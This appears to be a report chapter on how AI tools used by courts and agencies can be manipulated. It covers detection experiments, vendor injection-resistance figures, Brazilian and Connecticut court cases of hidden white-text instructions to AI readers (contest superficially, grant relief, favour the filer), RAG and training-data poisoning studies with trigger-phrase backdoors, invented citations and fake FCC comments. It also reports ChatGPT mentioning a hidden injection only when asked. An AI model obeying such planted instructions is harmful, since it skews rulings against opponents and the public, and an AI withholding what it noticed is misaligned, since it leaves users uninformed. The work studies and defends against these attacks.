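The detector caught 99.31% of the team's injections and flagged none of the genuine opinions. Removing the flagged opinions lowered the misalignment rate by only about ten points, probably because many of the remaining changes had nothing to do with injections. The untrained model was bad at following a majority rule even when nobody attacked it, and deleting an opinion gives it a different group to describe. The team recalculated the majority without the missing participant, but this corrects only the standard used to judge the model, not the model's errors. The 57.9% therefore probably includes a good deal of ordinary unreliability. The extra training addressed that unreliability directly, which would explain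 why it brought the largest improvement.

The second layer is also the closest the experiment comes to testing fixed labels against free text. It lowered the rate by a modest six points, but little injected text was left for it to neutralise by then. The layer added free-text reasons to each label, so the result doesn't show what labels alone would have achieved.

Other methods did worse than the full defence. Training the model to prefer valid statements over injected ones, combined with two recent security techniques, brought the rate to 46–47%, about the same as the detector alone. Giving an untrained model a calculator to count the opinions did much better, at 29.6%. More complex setups with several AI agents added no improvement. The calculator is perhaps the chapter's most useful result for an agency that can't train a model, because instructions in a comment can't affect the software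 that does the counting.

Even on prompts with no injection, the defence changed the label of about 15% of the statements. Under attack, between 27% and 29% of the statements that originally disagreed with a policy still became ambiguous. Injections against a policy also moved 21.1% of ambiguous statements to agreement, the opposite of their intended effect. That looks more like a fault in the trained model than a successful attack. The team had left ambiguous cases out of the training data because including them made training unstable.

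The 99.31% figure also needs care because the same team wrote both the injections and the detector's rules, and the injections came from 40 templates with the policy filled in. The rules include a ban on mentioning AI or any technical process in the system. That did no harm with opinions about pesticides or the BBC, but it might cause the detector to delete honest responses to a consultation on AI regulation. Gudiño-Rosero warns more generally that attackers will study any detector once it is public and write text to get past it. Public bodies have other defences, some of which don't depend on recognising an attack.

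### Injection resistance in leading models

Models larger and newer than the seven in the experiment resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios of a test where the model operated a web browser. The figure comes from the *System Card* (2026), the safety document Anthropic published with the model in July. In a broader test by Gray Swan, a security firm, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

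OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, which it updated in August 2026, cover two kinds of attack. In the first, another AI system played a user trying to override the model's instructions, and it succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol, one of the model's three versions. In the second, the instructions were hidden in outside material. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, these attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. A public body's situation is closer to the second kind, because its own staff give the instructions while strangers supply the text.

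Both companies have since released stronger models. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed Anthropic's system card for its newest models. That card has a section on prompt injection in agents. Newer models are not always more resistant to injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

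Much of the protection can lie outside the model. In Anthropic's browser test in May 2026, 31.5% of attempts to hijack Opus 4.8 succeeded without additional safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. An agency that builds its own tool on the same model should not assume that it gets the lower rate, because the safeguards were part of the setup that Anthropic tested.

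Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. The blog SuperAlign lists results from Anthropic's tests on an agent that controls a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was still 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 200 attempts would almost always include a success, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. In the same tests, none of 200 attempts succeeded against a coding agent with a narrow set of tools. A tool that can only sort comments under fixed headings is similarly narrow, but the coding result doesn't establish that attacks on such a tool would also fail.

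Even with no successful attacks in 129 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, by a common statistical rule of thumb. That estimate assumes the trials resemble the attacks people will actually try. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

None of these tests measures whether a comment can distort a summary, which is what a rulemaking agency would most want to know. They were designed for agents, where an attack typically succeeds when the software does something it shouldn't, such as sending data to a stranger. A model could score well on all of them and still write a summary that leaves out the evidence on cancer, because that omission involves no forbidden action. The companies' tests are harsher than a real docket in another respect, because an attacker who gets 15 or 200 attempts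 may learn from the failures, while a commenter usually sends one text and never sees the model's output.

The companies also measure different things. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score, where higher is better, on attacks that OpenAI already knew about. VentureBeat points out that this score can't be compared directly with Anthropic's attack success rates. The 57.9% from the consensus experiment includes every change of label, whatever caused it, so comparing it with Opus 5's 2.0% doesn't show how much safer models have become.

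Public bodies don't necessarily run the latest models. The GPT-4o model behind Consult, for example, was a year old in May 2025. Some agencies may choose small models because they are cheap and can run on the agency's own computers, which is attractive when submissions contain personal details. For those agencies, the experiment with seven small models may be a better guide than the scores of Opus 5.

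## Hidden instructions found in court filings

Courts have the clearest public record of people trying to instruct a government body's AI, because a judge who finds hidden text normally asks whoever filed it for an explanation and gives written reasons for any penalty. Most of the documented cases come from Brazil, where a series came to light starting in May 2026, and one comes from Connecticut.

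### The Parauapebas ruling

Two lawyers in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, filed a labour claim for a worker seeking recognition as an employee, severance, overtime and hazard pay. The petition also contained an instruction, in white text on the white page, for any AI to contest the claim only superficially. On 12 May 2026 the labour court fined the two lawyers 10% of the claim's value, about R$84,250, and reported them to the state bar and the regional court's disciplinary office. Sagin calls the ruling the first public precedent in Brazil for punishing lawyers over prompt injection.

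Accounts differ on how the line was found. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, credits Galileu, the AI tool that all of Brazil's labour courts can use to help draft rulings. Sagin writes that the court noticed something odd about the document's form and changed the font colour to reveal the text. Both may be right if Galileu reported an instruction and the judge then looked for it on the page. If Galileu did report it, the line had reached a court's model, which flagged it as suspicious.

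The legal basis for the fine is debatable. Brazil's code of civil procedure lets a judge fine someone up to 20% of a claim's value for an act that offends the dignity of the courts, but it generally exempts lawyers, whom the bar disciplines. The judge set the exemption aside, reasoning that only the lawyers write a petition, that the client lacks the knowledge and access to insert a command, and that a lawyer who sabotages the judicial system is no longer exercising the independence that the exemption protects. Sagin finds this reasoning solid. But the exemption protects lawyers from the judges they appear before, and here the judge himself decided that it didn't apply. Still, hiding a command in a petition is very far from ordinary advocacy.

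The judge set the penalty at half the maximum partly because the hidden line had done no harm. The employer never responded to the claim, so the line had no defence to weaken, and the worker won part of the claim by default.

### Whom the Parauapebas text targeted

The ruling describes an attack on the judicial system, although the wording of the hidden line suggests that its target was the employer's lawyer. The employer never answered the petition, but that doesn't weaken this reading, because the lawyers couldn't have known this when they wrote it.

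The lawyers also came close to admitting that opposing counsel was their target. Tavares (2026), in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, reports that they rejected the fine and said the command was meant to "protect the client from AI itself". An AI that drafts the employer's defence is a threat to the worker, but it is hard to see what the client would need protection from if the AI were helping a judge write a ruling, since it wouldn't be contesting anything.

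There is some evidence on the other side. The line addressed artificial intelligence in general, and the region's labour courts already had an AI tool, Galileu. IAB's *Prompt injection em petições judiciais* (2026), a proposal a member submitted to the Brazilian lawyers' institute two weeks later, describes the command as an attempt to influence the court's tool. But this shows only that a court's AI could have read the line, and is weak evidence of what the lawyers intended.

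The judge treated the offence as complete once the line was filed, regardless of which side's software it might reach, so he didn't need to settle the question. That rule is simple to apply, but it treats tricking an opponent's chatbot and trying to steer a judge as the same wrong, when the second seems clearly worse.

### Other cases in Brazil's lower courts and the STJ

In a São Paulo case, the hidden text was plainly aimed at the court. A lawyer suing a bank filed a petition in 2025 with a paragraph in white text that told any AI agent to grant free legal aid, grant any urgent relief requested and summon the defendant. Only a court can do these things, and granting legal aid and summoning the defendant are routine early steps that an office might be tempted to automate. The court found the paragraph in May 2026, through what it called "adequate and supervised" use of its own AI tools,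 and on 19 May the judge ordered the lawyer to explain himself. By then the petition had been in the court's files for more than four months. The lawyer's firm said that many people work on its petitions and that it was investigating where the text came from.

In a case in Ibirité, Minas Gerais, a lawyer suing Banco BMG hid text across the 20 pages of an appeal, instructing a chatbot to favour the claimant in any summary. The bank's law firm found the text and told the court, and on 29 May a judge fined the lawyer R$8,100. It is unclear whether any AI at the court had processed the appeal.

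In another case involving Galileu, a lawyer in Salvador, Bahia, put a hidden prompt in a document to influence the tool, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). Galileu detected the prompt, and the regional labour court imposed a fine and called for further investigation. This account comes from an AI-generated summary, so it is weaker evidence than a ruling or a reporter's account.

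The harshest response in Rondônia came from the state bar. After a judge found hidden commands in a petition, the bar's president suspended the lawyer from practice as a precaution, without waiting for the court's formal notice. Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reports that the bar cited the gravity of the facts and the wide public reaction, and that its council still had to confirm the decision. A suspension can cost a lawyer far more than R$8,100, and the bar imposed this one while still investigating whether the lawyer had used the technique.

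In a murder case linked to Paraíba, a defence petition asked any AI reading it to interpret the text so as to accept the defence's arguments. RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) places the filing at the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional questions. The matter went to federal prosecutors and the Paraíba bar to investigate for irregularities.

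The STJ had by then been investigating for months, having opened an internal inquiry on 20 May into attempts by lawyers and law firms to manipulate its systems. STJ (2026), the minutes of a committee meeting on 3 June, records a preliminary analysis of how to detect prompt injection. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports the court's November announcement that it had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. STJ justice Luis Felipe Salomão said that everyday systems all have barriers against this kind of fraud. The judiciary's national AI committee finished the technical opinion behind CNJ (2026), the National Council of Justice's guidance on defences, just fifteen days after the Parauapebas ruling.

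### The Supreme Court cases

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court reported its first case of hidden instructions in a filing in September 2026. The filing came from a lawyer for a Black civil servant whom the Minas Gerais prosecutor's office had appointed under a racial quota. The state's courts annulled the appointment, holding that the post should have gone to a candidate from the general list, and she appealed. Her lawyer's filing contained two identical hidden passages, each labelled as strong arguments for hearing and granting the appeal. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) describes more than 400 words of hidden text that argued her side and suggested the outcome.

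A tool built by the court's IT department to detect malicious interference found the passages, according to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026). Cristiano Zanin, the justice in charge of the case, said he does not use AI in his analyses. So the passages probably never reached a model helping to decide the appeal.

The lawyer admitted what he had done and took personal responsibility, saying that his client knew nothing about it. He said he had acted out of "anguish" because the lower courts had not examined his argument. On 25 September, the first day of an online vote, Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him two monthly minimum wages, or R$3,242. The fine was still a proposal because two votes were not enough to decide the matter. Zanin also had the case reported to the bar and to federal prosecutors.

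Most of the hidden text was argument that the lawyer could have made visibly. Hiding it gave him a chance to influence an AI reader without the other side being able to reply. Although much of the text contained no instructions, hiding it was more serious than a formatting trick because it resembled a private letter to the judge.

The second case followed within days. On 30 September Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 over a hidden line in a petition for a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 8 January 2023, when rioters invaded the seats of Brazil's three branches of government. *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) and *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) both report the fine. The line was an instruction to deny all GPT commands. This seems unlikely to have helped the client, since a model that obeyed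 would presumably refuse to work on the petition at all. The court's technical staff found the line and classed it as a possible attempt to bypass safety mechanisms or override the official system's instructions.

This lawyer denied writing the line and said he had only filed a finished document that another lawyer had given him. By early November he had appealed. The São Paulo firm gave a similar answer. Such claims are hard to test because invisible text survives when someone copies a document or reuses a template. A court can avoid the problem by holding whoever signs a filing responsible for everything in it, as the Parauapebas judge did. That gives lawyers a good reason to check their files, but it can also punish a careless lawyer as if he had been dishonest.

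The penalties don't closely match the seriousness of the conduct. The Parauapebas fine was about 26 times the one that Zanin and Moraes proposed for a lawyer who admitted hiding text from the country's highest court. Much of the gap arose because the labour judge set the fine as a percentage of a large claim. The lawyer's admission may also have counted in his favour.

### *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*

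Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. In July 2026 he filed documents with instructions in white, 3-point type. The instructions told any AI model to produce output that agreed with his filing and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error.

Someone at the court found the hidden text without software, after noticing that two documents had more white space than Elliott's other filings. The court ordered him to explain and warned him specifically about concealed text. He hid text again after the warning, and once more on the morning of the hearing.

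Connecticut's existing court rule on AI requires people to verify what an AI tool produces before they file it. In his ruling on 6 August, Judge Walter Spader Jr. found that the rule did not cover Elliott's conduct, because it deals with unreliable output and Elliott had tampered with the input. He relied instead on the duty to be honest with the court and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He also cited a Brazilian ruling on prompt injection, which he had translated with Google's Gemini.

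Spader's main argument concerns the other side's right to answer. A filing goes to both the court and the opponent, who must be able to trust that what they see is what the filer wrote. He compared hidden instructions to an *ex parte* communication, a private approach to a judge that the other party doesn't know about. According to 404 Media, he also compared them to an automated agent secretly contacting a juror during a trial. This reasoning applies whether or not a model obeys the instructions, and it would cover the 400 words of hidden argument in the Brazilian appointment case as well as a direct command.

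The sanction was mild. Elliott must now file printed copies instead of filing electronically, but his lawsuit continues. Berman quotes the judge as calling this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the problem. It suits the conduct because white text doesn't show up on paper. Spader accepted that people without lawyers deserve some latitude for their lack of legal training, but he held that this does not extend to misusing the process.

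Elliott told 404 Media that his "audit" could have had only two results. Either the court had no AI reviewer and nobody would ever discover the instruction, or it had one and the instruction would expose it. The first part was wrong, since a person found the text. The second is doubtful, because if a model had followed the instruction, Elliott would have received a favourable ruling that looked the same as one from a judge who agreed with him.

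404 Media ran a small test by giving Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asking for a decision. The decision it generated went against Elliott. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, the response was that ChatGPT had noticed the instruction and ignored it. One run on one model is weak evidence, and a model's account of its own reasoning is not always accurate. ChatGPT's output mentioned the injection only after the reporters asked about it, so a clerk with no reason to ask might never have learned that the text was there.

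### What the detected cases can show

None of the accounts of these nine cases describes hidden text changing a ruling, but how the cases came to light makes this less reassuring.

| Case | Who or what found the text | Did an AI read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas | Galileu or the judge (accounts differ) | Probably |
| São Paulo | Court, using its AI tools | Yes |
| Ibirité | Opposing law firm | Unclear |
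| Bahia | Galileu | Yes |
| Rondônia | A judge's ruling identified it | Unclear |
| Paraíba (STJ murder case) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Supreme Court, civil servant's appeal | Court's detection tool | Justice says he uses no AI |
| Supreme Court, 8 January defendant | Court's technical staff | Unclear |
| Connecticut | A person at the court | Not at the court |

An AI tool that reports a hidden instruction has usually not followed it, so the cases discovered this way are mostly failures, however often other attempts succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawyers hide 1,000 instructions and the courts' models follow 100 of them. If the courts discover 10% of the failures, because the model flags them, but only 1% of the successes, they will know of 90 failures and one success. The known cases would suggest a success rate of about 1%, when the real one is 10%.

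The bias could also run in the opposite direction. When an AI system obeys a hidden instruction, its summary is sometimes so lopsided that a judge goes back to the file, and an opponent who loses has a strong motive to look for the reason. But an instruction that slightly skews the summary in a close case would probably go unnoticed.

The totals are also a poor measure of how many people try. RedeTV! cites a count by the television programme *Fantástico* of 83 cases identified by Brazil's courts by the start of November. RedeTV! says they came from state courts, the STJ and the Supreme Court, so the count may leave out labour-court cases such as Parauapebas and Bahia. The STJ's figure of at least 40 counts filings, and one case can contain several. Some of the 40 may already be among the 83, so adding the two numbers could count them twice. A single firm's template could account for several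 of the 40 filings, so fewer than 40 lawyers may have been dishonest.

The number of known cases also rises when courts start looking for them. The Supreme Court had never reported a hidden instruction before its IT department's tool found one, and a second became public within a week. Better detection is the simpler explanation, although a sudden wave of attempts is possible. The São Paulo petition had also gone unnoticed since 2025. The headline of Tavares's report quotes a description of the known cases as only "the tip of the iceberg", which may well be true, but nobody has measured how many remain undetected.

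An auditor could estimate how often court filings contain hidden instructions. According to Sagin, Codex, the judiciary's national archive, held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents in plain text in 2023. The auditor could search a random sample for sentences addressed to an AI. Because plain text doesn't record colour, the auditor would then have to check whether those sentences are visible on the original page. If 10,000 randomly chosen filings contained no hidden instructions, the true rate would probably be below about 3 in 10,000. To learn how often the attempts work, a court would also have to run its tools on the affected filings with and without the hidden text and compare the results.

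### Cases outside the courts

None of these rulings and reports describes a confirmed prompt injection in a rulemaking docket, a public consultation or a petition to government. Since they are about courts, this is weak evidence that none has happened, and such a case could stay unknown for several reasons.

A court filing has an opponent who is paid to read it closely, which is how the Ibirité text was found, but nobody has that job for a comment on a proposed rule. The person who caught Elliott could compare his documents with many earlier ones, but an agency may hear from a commenter only once. The officials who checked Consult's themes spent only seconds on each response and weren't looking for hidden text.

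An agency that found a hidden instruction might also have no reason to announce it, since an official can delete the line without explaining why, as a judge must when punishing someone. Agencies may not have the legal power to impose penalties like those in Brazil, and without a penalty there is usually no ruling for a reporter to find. Copies of a comment sent in a mass campaign may never appear in the public docket.

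Attempts may also be rarer outside the courts. One petition can decide a case worth hundreds of thousands of reais, but one comment among thousands seldom decides a rule, and many commenters don't know whether the agency uses AI. A company with a lot at stake in a single rule probably has the strongest incentive to try, but it also has the most to lose if caught.

Researchers could check much of this without an agency's help. 404 Media downloaded Elliott's filings from the court's website and found the hidden text. Anyone can check attachments on Regulations.gov the same way, by comparing the text extracted from each file with the visible page. Large dockets from 2025 onwards at agencies that have said they use AI to read comments would be the best place to start.

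## False evidence and poisoned source material

Comparing a file's extracted text with its visible page can expose a hidden instruction, but not an invented study in the visible text. Such a study can mislead an official in three ways. A model may repeat its findings in a summary, a system may store it in a reference collection and retrieve it years later for another task, or a developer may collect it from the web and train a new model on it. The last two are harder to undo, but so far only researchers have demonstrated them, on their own test systems.

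### False claims in a summary

A good summary of the solvent maker's comment will mention the made-up fire tests, since they are the comment's main argument. That summary would pass DSIT's accuracy checks, which measure whether Consult summarizes a response faithfully, not whether the response is true.

A careful summary would at least attribute the tests to the company, but the attribution can disappear when a tool merges comments into themes. A theme such as "The substitute is a fire risk" doesn't name the source, and a chart with a count of the 300 people who mentioned it doesn't show that they all relied on one false report.

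The false tests succeed only if the official who reads the summary, the agency's chemists, and every opponent who reads the docket all miss the problem. AI mainly weakens the chemists' check, because a chemist who gets only a summary can't notice that the report names no laboratory. Opponents may be the best protection when a rule is contested, though probably few of them open the attachments.

If staff remove the false report before they run the tool, it does no harm. If they remove it after running the tool, they have to produce the summary again and reread anything they drafted from it. Once the agency has finished the rule, deleting the comment does not change the rule, and the error can last as long as the rule does.

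### Documents that staff retrieve later

Many AI tools answer a question by first searching a collection of documents and adding the closest passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An agency might build such a collection from its old dockets so that staff can ask what the agency already knows about a chemical. Three years later, the tool could present the false fire tests to an official who is deciding on a permit and has never heard of the solvent rule or the company's stake in it.

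In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), Yingyan He tested how well planted documents work. The test system used the British government's guidance on building regulations to answer questions. The test used 150 questions whose answers anyone could check against the guidance, such as the required width of an escape stair. For each question, the simulated attacker added five passages containing a wrong answer. An attack counted as successful only if the system gave the planted answer, left out the correct one and did not refuse to answer.

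The attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%. The search retrieved the planted text every time, even with only one planted passage per question, so in most cases the model had the false figure in its prompt and still didn't adopt it. When it did, readers couldn't tell from the tone that the answer was wrong. Accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points under attack, while the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points.

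Another attack used a fabricated notice of an amendment to the guidance, and all 18 answers in that test repeated it. Many still gave the correct figure, so a builder could get the right stair width along with news of an amendment that doesn't exist. A test that checked only the figure would pass such an answer.

The thesis also suggests that deleting a submission may not be enough. Besides passages from the documents, the system stored short software-written descriptions of the things the documents mention and how they relate. Yingyan He blocked the passages of one genuine amendment that was missing from the list of approved documents, but its wording still reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases where this could be measured. A deleted file's wording could presumably survive in the same way, though the test involved blocking rather than deletion. The agency would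 have to rebuild everything the software had derived from the file, then track down the answers that staff had already used.

Whoever admits documents to the collection has the first chance to catch a false document. After that, catching it depends on each user opening the source behind an answer. Newer documents don't necessarily displace it, so it can keep misleading people for as long as the collection exists.

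None of this shows that anyone has poisoned an agency's system. The thesis tested one system holding 850 passages, and the simulated attacker put documents straight into it. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) used much larger collections of about 2.7 million and 5.2 million Wikipedia passages, but its planted passages were also written for particular questions. A commenter would have to guess what an official will ask years later. The agency would also have to add public submissions to a reference collection. DSIT describes Consult as working only on the responses to one consultation.

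Courts have more reason to worry because some court tools search background collections. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça lists contamination of such a collection among the incidents Brazilian courts should be ready to handle. The listing is a precaution and does not mean that contamination has happened.

### Public text in training data

Developers train models largely on text from the public web, which includes public dockets. The agency doesn't see the training data, so it couldn't notice if a false comment got in. The comment would still have to get past the developer's filters, and its effect would have to get past the developer's later tests.

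The largest study of this route is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). To test whether a trigger phrase in a prompt would make a model produce gibberish, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

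The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

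The number 250 is easy to misapply to a docket, because a false claim about a solvent competes with every accurate text about that solvent. Gibberish after a rare phrase has no such competition, since no other document shows the model what should follow the phrase. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that an attacker's main obstacle is getting text into the training data. The team also didn't test whether the effect survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text also changes during training.

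Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined both the obstacle and the later training. They simulated adding comments to ordinary web pages and tracked the comments through the steps developers use to prepare data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplied together, these rates give an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. That chance is small, but an attacker with commenting software can try many pages.

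The team then trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Such text resembles a slanted submission more than gibberish does. Before assistant training, the largest model at the highest dose preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After assistant training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so most of the effect had disappeared. This is mildly reassuring about the finished models that agencies use, although they are vastly larger than those tested.

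Once a false belief takes hold, correcting it may not fully work. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The model later mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, often without the false number, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The claim appeared most often when the model was asked for a public briefing, in seven of nine answers.

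In another of their experiments, which used false capital cities, training the model on the true ones restored correct answers to direct questions but didn't correct the decisions that depended on those facts. An official who asked the model directly and got the right answer could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

The bushfire posts made up 1.76% of the training text, about 10,000 times the share in the gibberish study. A docket would never make up that much of a commercial model's training data, but it might reach that share if an agency trained a model further on its own archive. That would make further training riskier than buying a model and using it unchanged.

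Deleting a comment from the web keeps it out of future training data but does not change a model that has already learned from it. The effect could last until the agency replaces the model. Graf and colleagues warn that developers may have to retrain the model from scratch. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour. This costs less than full retraining but is less certain to work.

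Neither of the two larger studies examined a government system or a docket. Souly's team put the documents into the training data themselves, and Graf's team simulated the comments to avoid harming real websites. The studies also did not try to measure how much of Regulations.gov ends up in anyone's training data.

### Invented citations in official filings

Invented citations are the best-documented false material in official channels, and many seem to come from people who trusted a chatbot. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) handles bid protests, in which companies challenge how an agency awards a contract. In one protest, over a Veterans Affairs cleaning contract worth up to $50 million, GAO couldn't find four of the decisions the company cited. The company apologised, according to Bloomberg Law's *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction* (2026). Washington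 Technology's *File-naming blunders doomed MAPS protest, not ambiguities* (2026) reports that another firm, JAAW, withdrew a false citation and promised to verify its sources independently.

Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* counts 31 such filings in American procurement tribunals in 2025. They led to 20 decisions, 15 warnings and two sanctions. Only three litigants admitted using a model. Eight denied it, but the law firm found their denials implausible. Some filings cite decisions that don't exist, while others attribute invented conclusions to real decisions. The invented conclusions are harder to catch, because a clerk who looks up the citation will find a real decision and may not read it.

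British planning offices have a similar problem. Planning Portal (2025) reports that paid services write objections to building projects within minutes, and that some AI-written objections have cited appeal decisions that don't exist. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident who sent more than 500 apparently AI-written emails about one housing application, including a 160-page report, full of errors, that criticised a 35-page transport statement. Council staff had to deal with this material whether or not the resident was sincere.

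Carelessness plausibly explains most of these cases, because an invented citation is a poor way to deceive anyone when an opponent can look it up in a minute. But the known cases may overrepresent carelessness, since someone who wanted to deceive an agency would more likely invent measurements, which nobody can look up.

Even the use of AI can be hard to establish. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) describes a British case with five fictitious citations, in which the judge could not find that AI was to blame but still referred the legal team to their regulators.

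Agencies also produce false citations themselves. In September 2026, Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* reported on a ruling against the US health department over its grant documents. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases of AI errors in official or quasi-official documents around the world. A reference collection limited to government documents would still include such errors.

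### Whether the response should depend on intent

Staff should remove a false study from the record and redo any work that relied on it, whether or not the sender knew it was false. They should keep the rest of the submission. If the resident who wrote about her well had cited a study that her chatbot invented, her own readings would still be evidence.

In *Raven Investigations & Security Consulting, LLC* (May 2025), GAO warned a protester about irregular citations. In *Oready, LLC* (August 2025), it gave another company its second warning. When Oready submitted irregular citations again, GAO dismissed its protests in September as an abuse of the process. This approach is sensible because it doesn't require proof of the company's intent. A first false citation may be an honest mistake, but after two warnings a company has little excuse for not checking.

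CIJMG asks Brazilian judges to distinguish negligent AI errors from deliberate manipulation. It suggests bad-faith penalties and a report to the bar for both, with a further fine and a referral to prosecutors only for manipulation. Actual penalties aren't reliably higher for manipulation. A federal court in Londrina fined a lawyer 20 monthly minimum wages over invented statutes and case law, ten times what two Supreme Court justices proposed for the lawyer who deliberately hid text in his client's appeal.

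Before opening a disciplinary case over false information generated by AI, the bar in the state of Goiás lets the lawyer agree to formally retract the material and take a course on using AI. A similarly lenient option would suit members of the public even better because, as Local Government Lawyer points out, people without lawyers may lack the expertise and money to check what an AI tells them about the law.

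Intent also affects how widely an agency should search. After a careless mistake, checking the sender's other citations is probably enough. If the solvent company invented its fire tests on purpose, staff should also look for the same claim in other comments, including the 300 letters from garage owners.

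## Comments in other people's names and inflated counts

Staff could not tell from the text alone that the 300 garage owners' letters were fake, since the names belong to real people who might well hold those views. Staff would have to ask the owners whether they wrote the letters, or notice something odd in the records submitted with them, such as the time or the sending address. Both methods have exposed real campaigns, though they usually leave it unclear how many comments were false and who was responsible.

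### The 2017 net neutrality docket

The largest known case dates from 2017, when the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The proposal drew about 22 million comments, a record.

The Pew Research Center found in the FCC's public data that on at least five occasions more than 24,000 identical comments arrived within a single second. The seven most common texts each appeared more than 500,000 times, and six of them opposed the rules. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and 57% came with duplicate or temporary email addresses, according to The Hill's *Study*.

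Pew's researchers counted two comments as copies if their cosine similarity was at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, YubaNet reported. Cosine similarity compares how often each word occurs in two texts. Two letters of 100 different words each would score 0.97 and count as copies if they shared 97 words. If they shared only 90, they would score 0.90 and count as separate letters, even though anyone comparing them would suspect a common source.

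Duplicates and bursts don't prove fraud, because a group that collects signatures for a month and uploads them together produces both. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, went further by using her legal powers to obtain internal documents from the campaign against the rules. In 2021 she concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, breaks down that figure.

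| Who sent the fake comments | Number | Position on net neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hired for a broadband industry campaign | Over 8.5 million | Against |
| One 19-year-old in California | Over 7.7 million | For |
| Unidentified | Over 1.6 million | For |

The fake comments on the two sides nearly cancelled out, with about 800,000 more supporting the rules than opposing them. The roughly four million comments that James did not class as fake presumably included many form letters.

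The industry's comments used the names of real people. Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the campaign and hired "lead generators", companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. Law&Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* describes the usual method. A website offered a reward, such as a discounted children's film, in exchange for personal details, and showed an invitation to oppose net neutrality alongside the offer. Only people who accepted the invitation were supposed to become commenters, but the lead generators copied names they already held and reported that those people had agreed. One company used details stolen in a data breach. Another comment was in the name of a Long Island man who had been dead for seven years.

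James did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and therefore did not find that they had broken New York law. She did say that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three of the lead generators settled with her. They had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns and helped produce over a million comments to the EPA, the FCC and the federal offshore energy bureau. Nobody has established how many of those comments were genuine.

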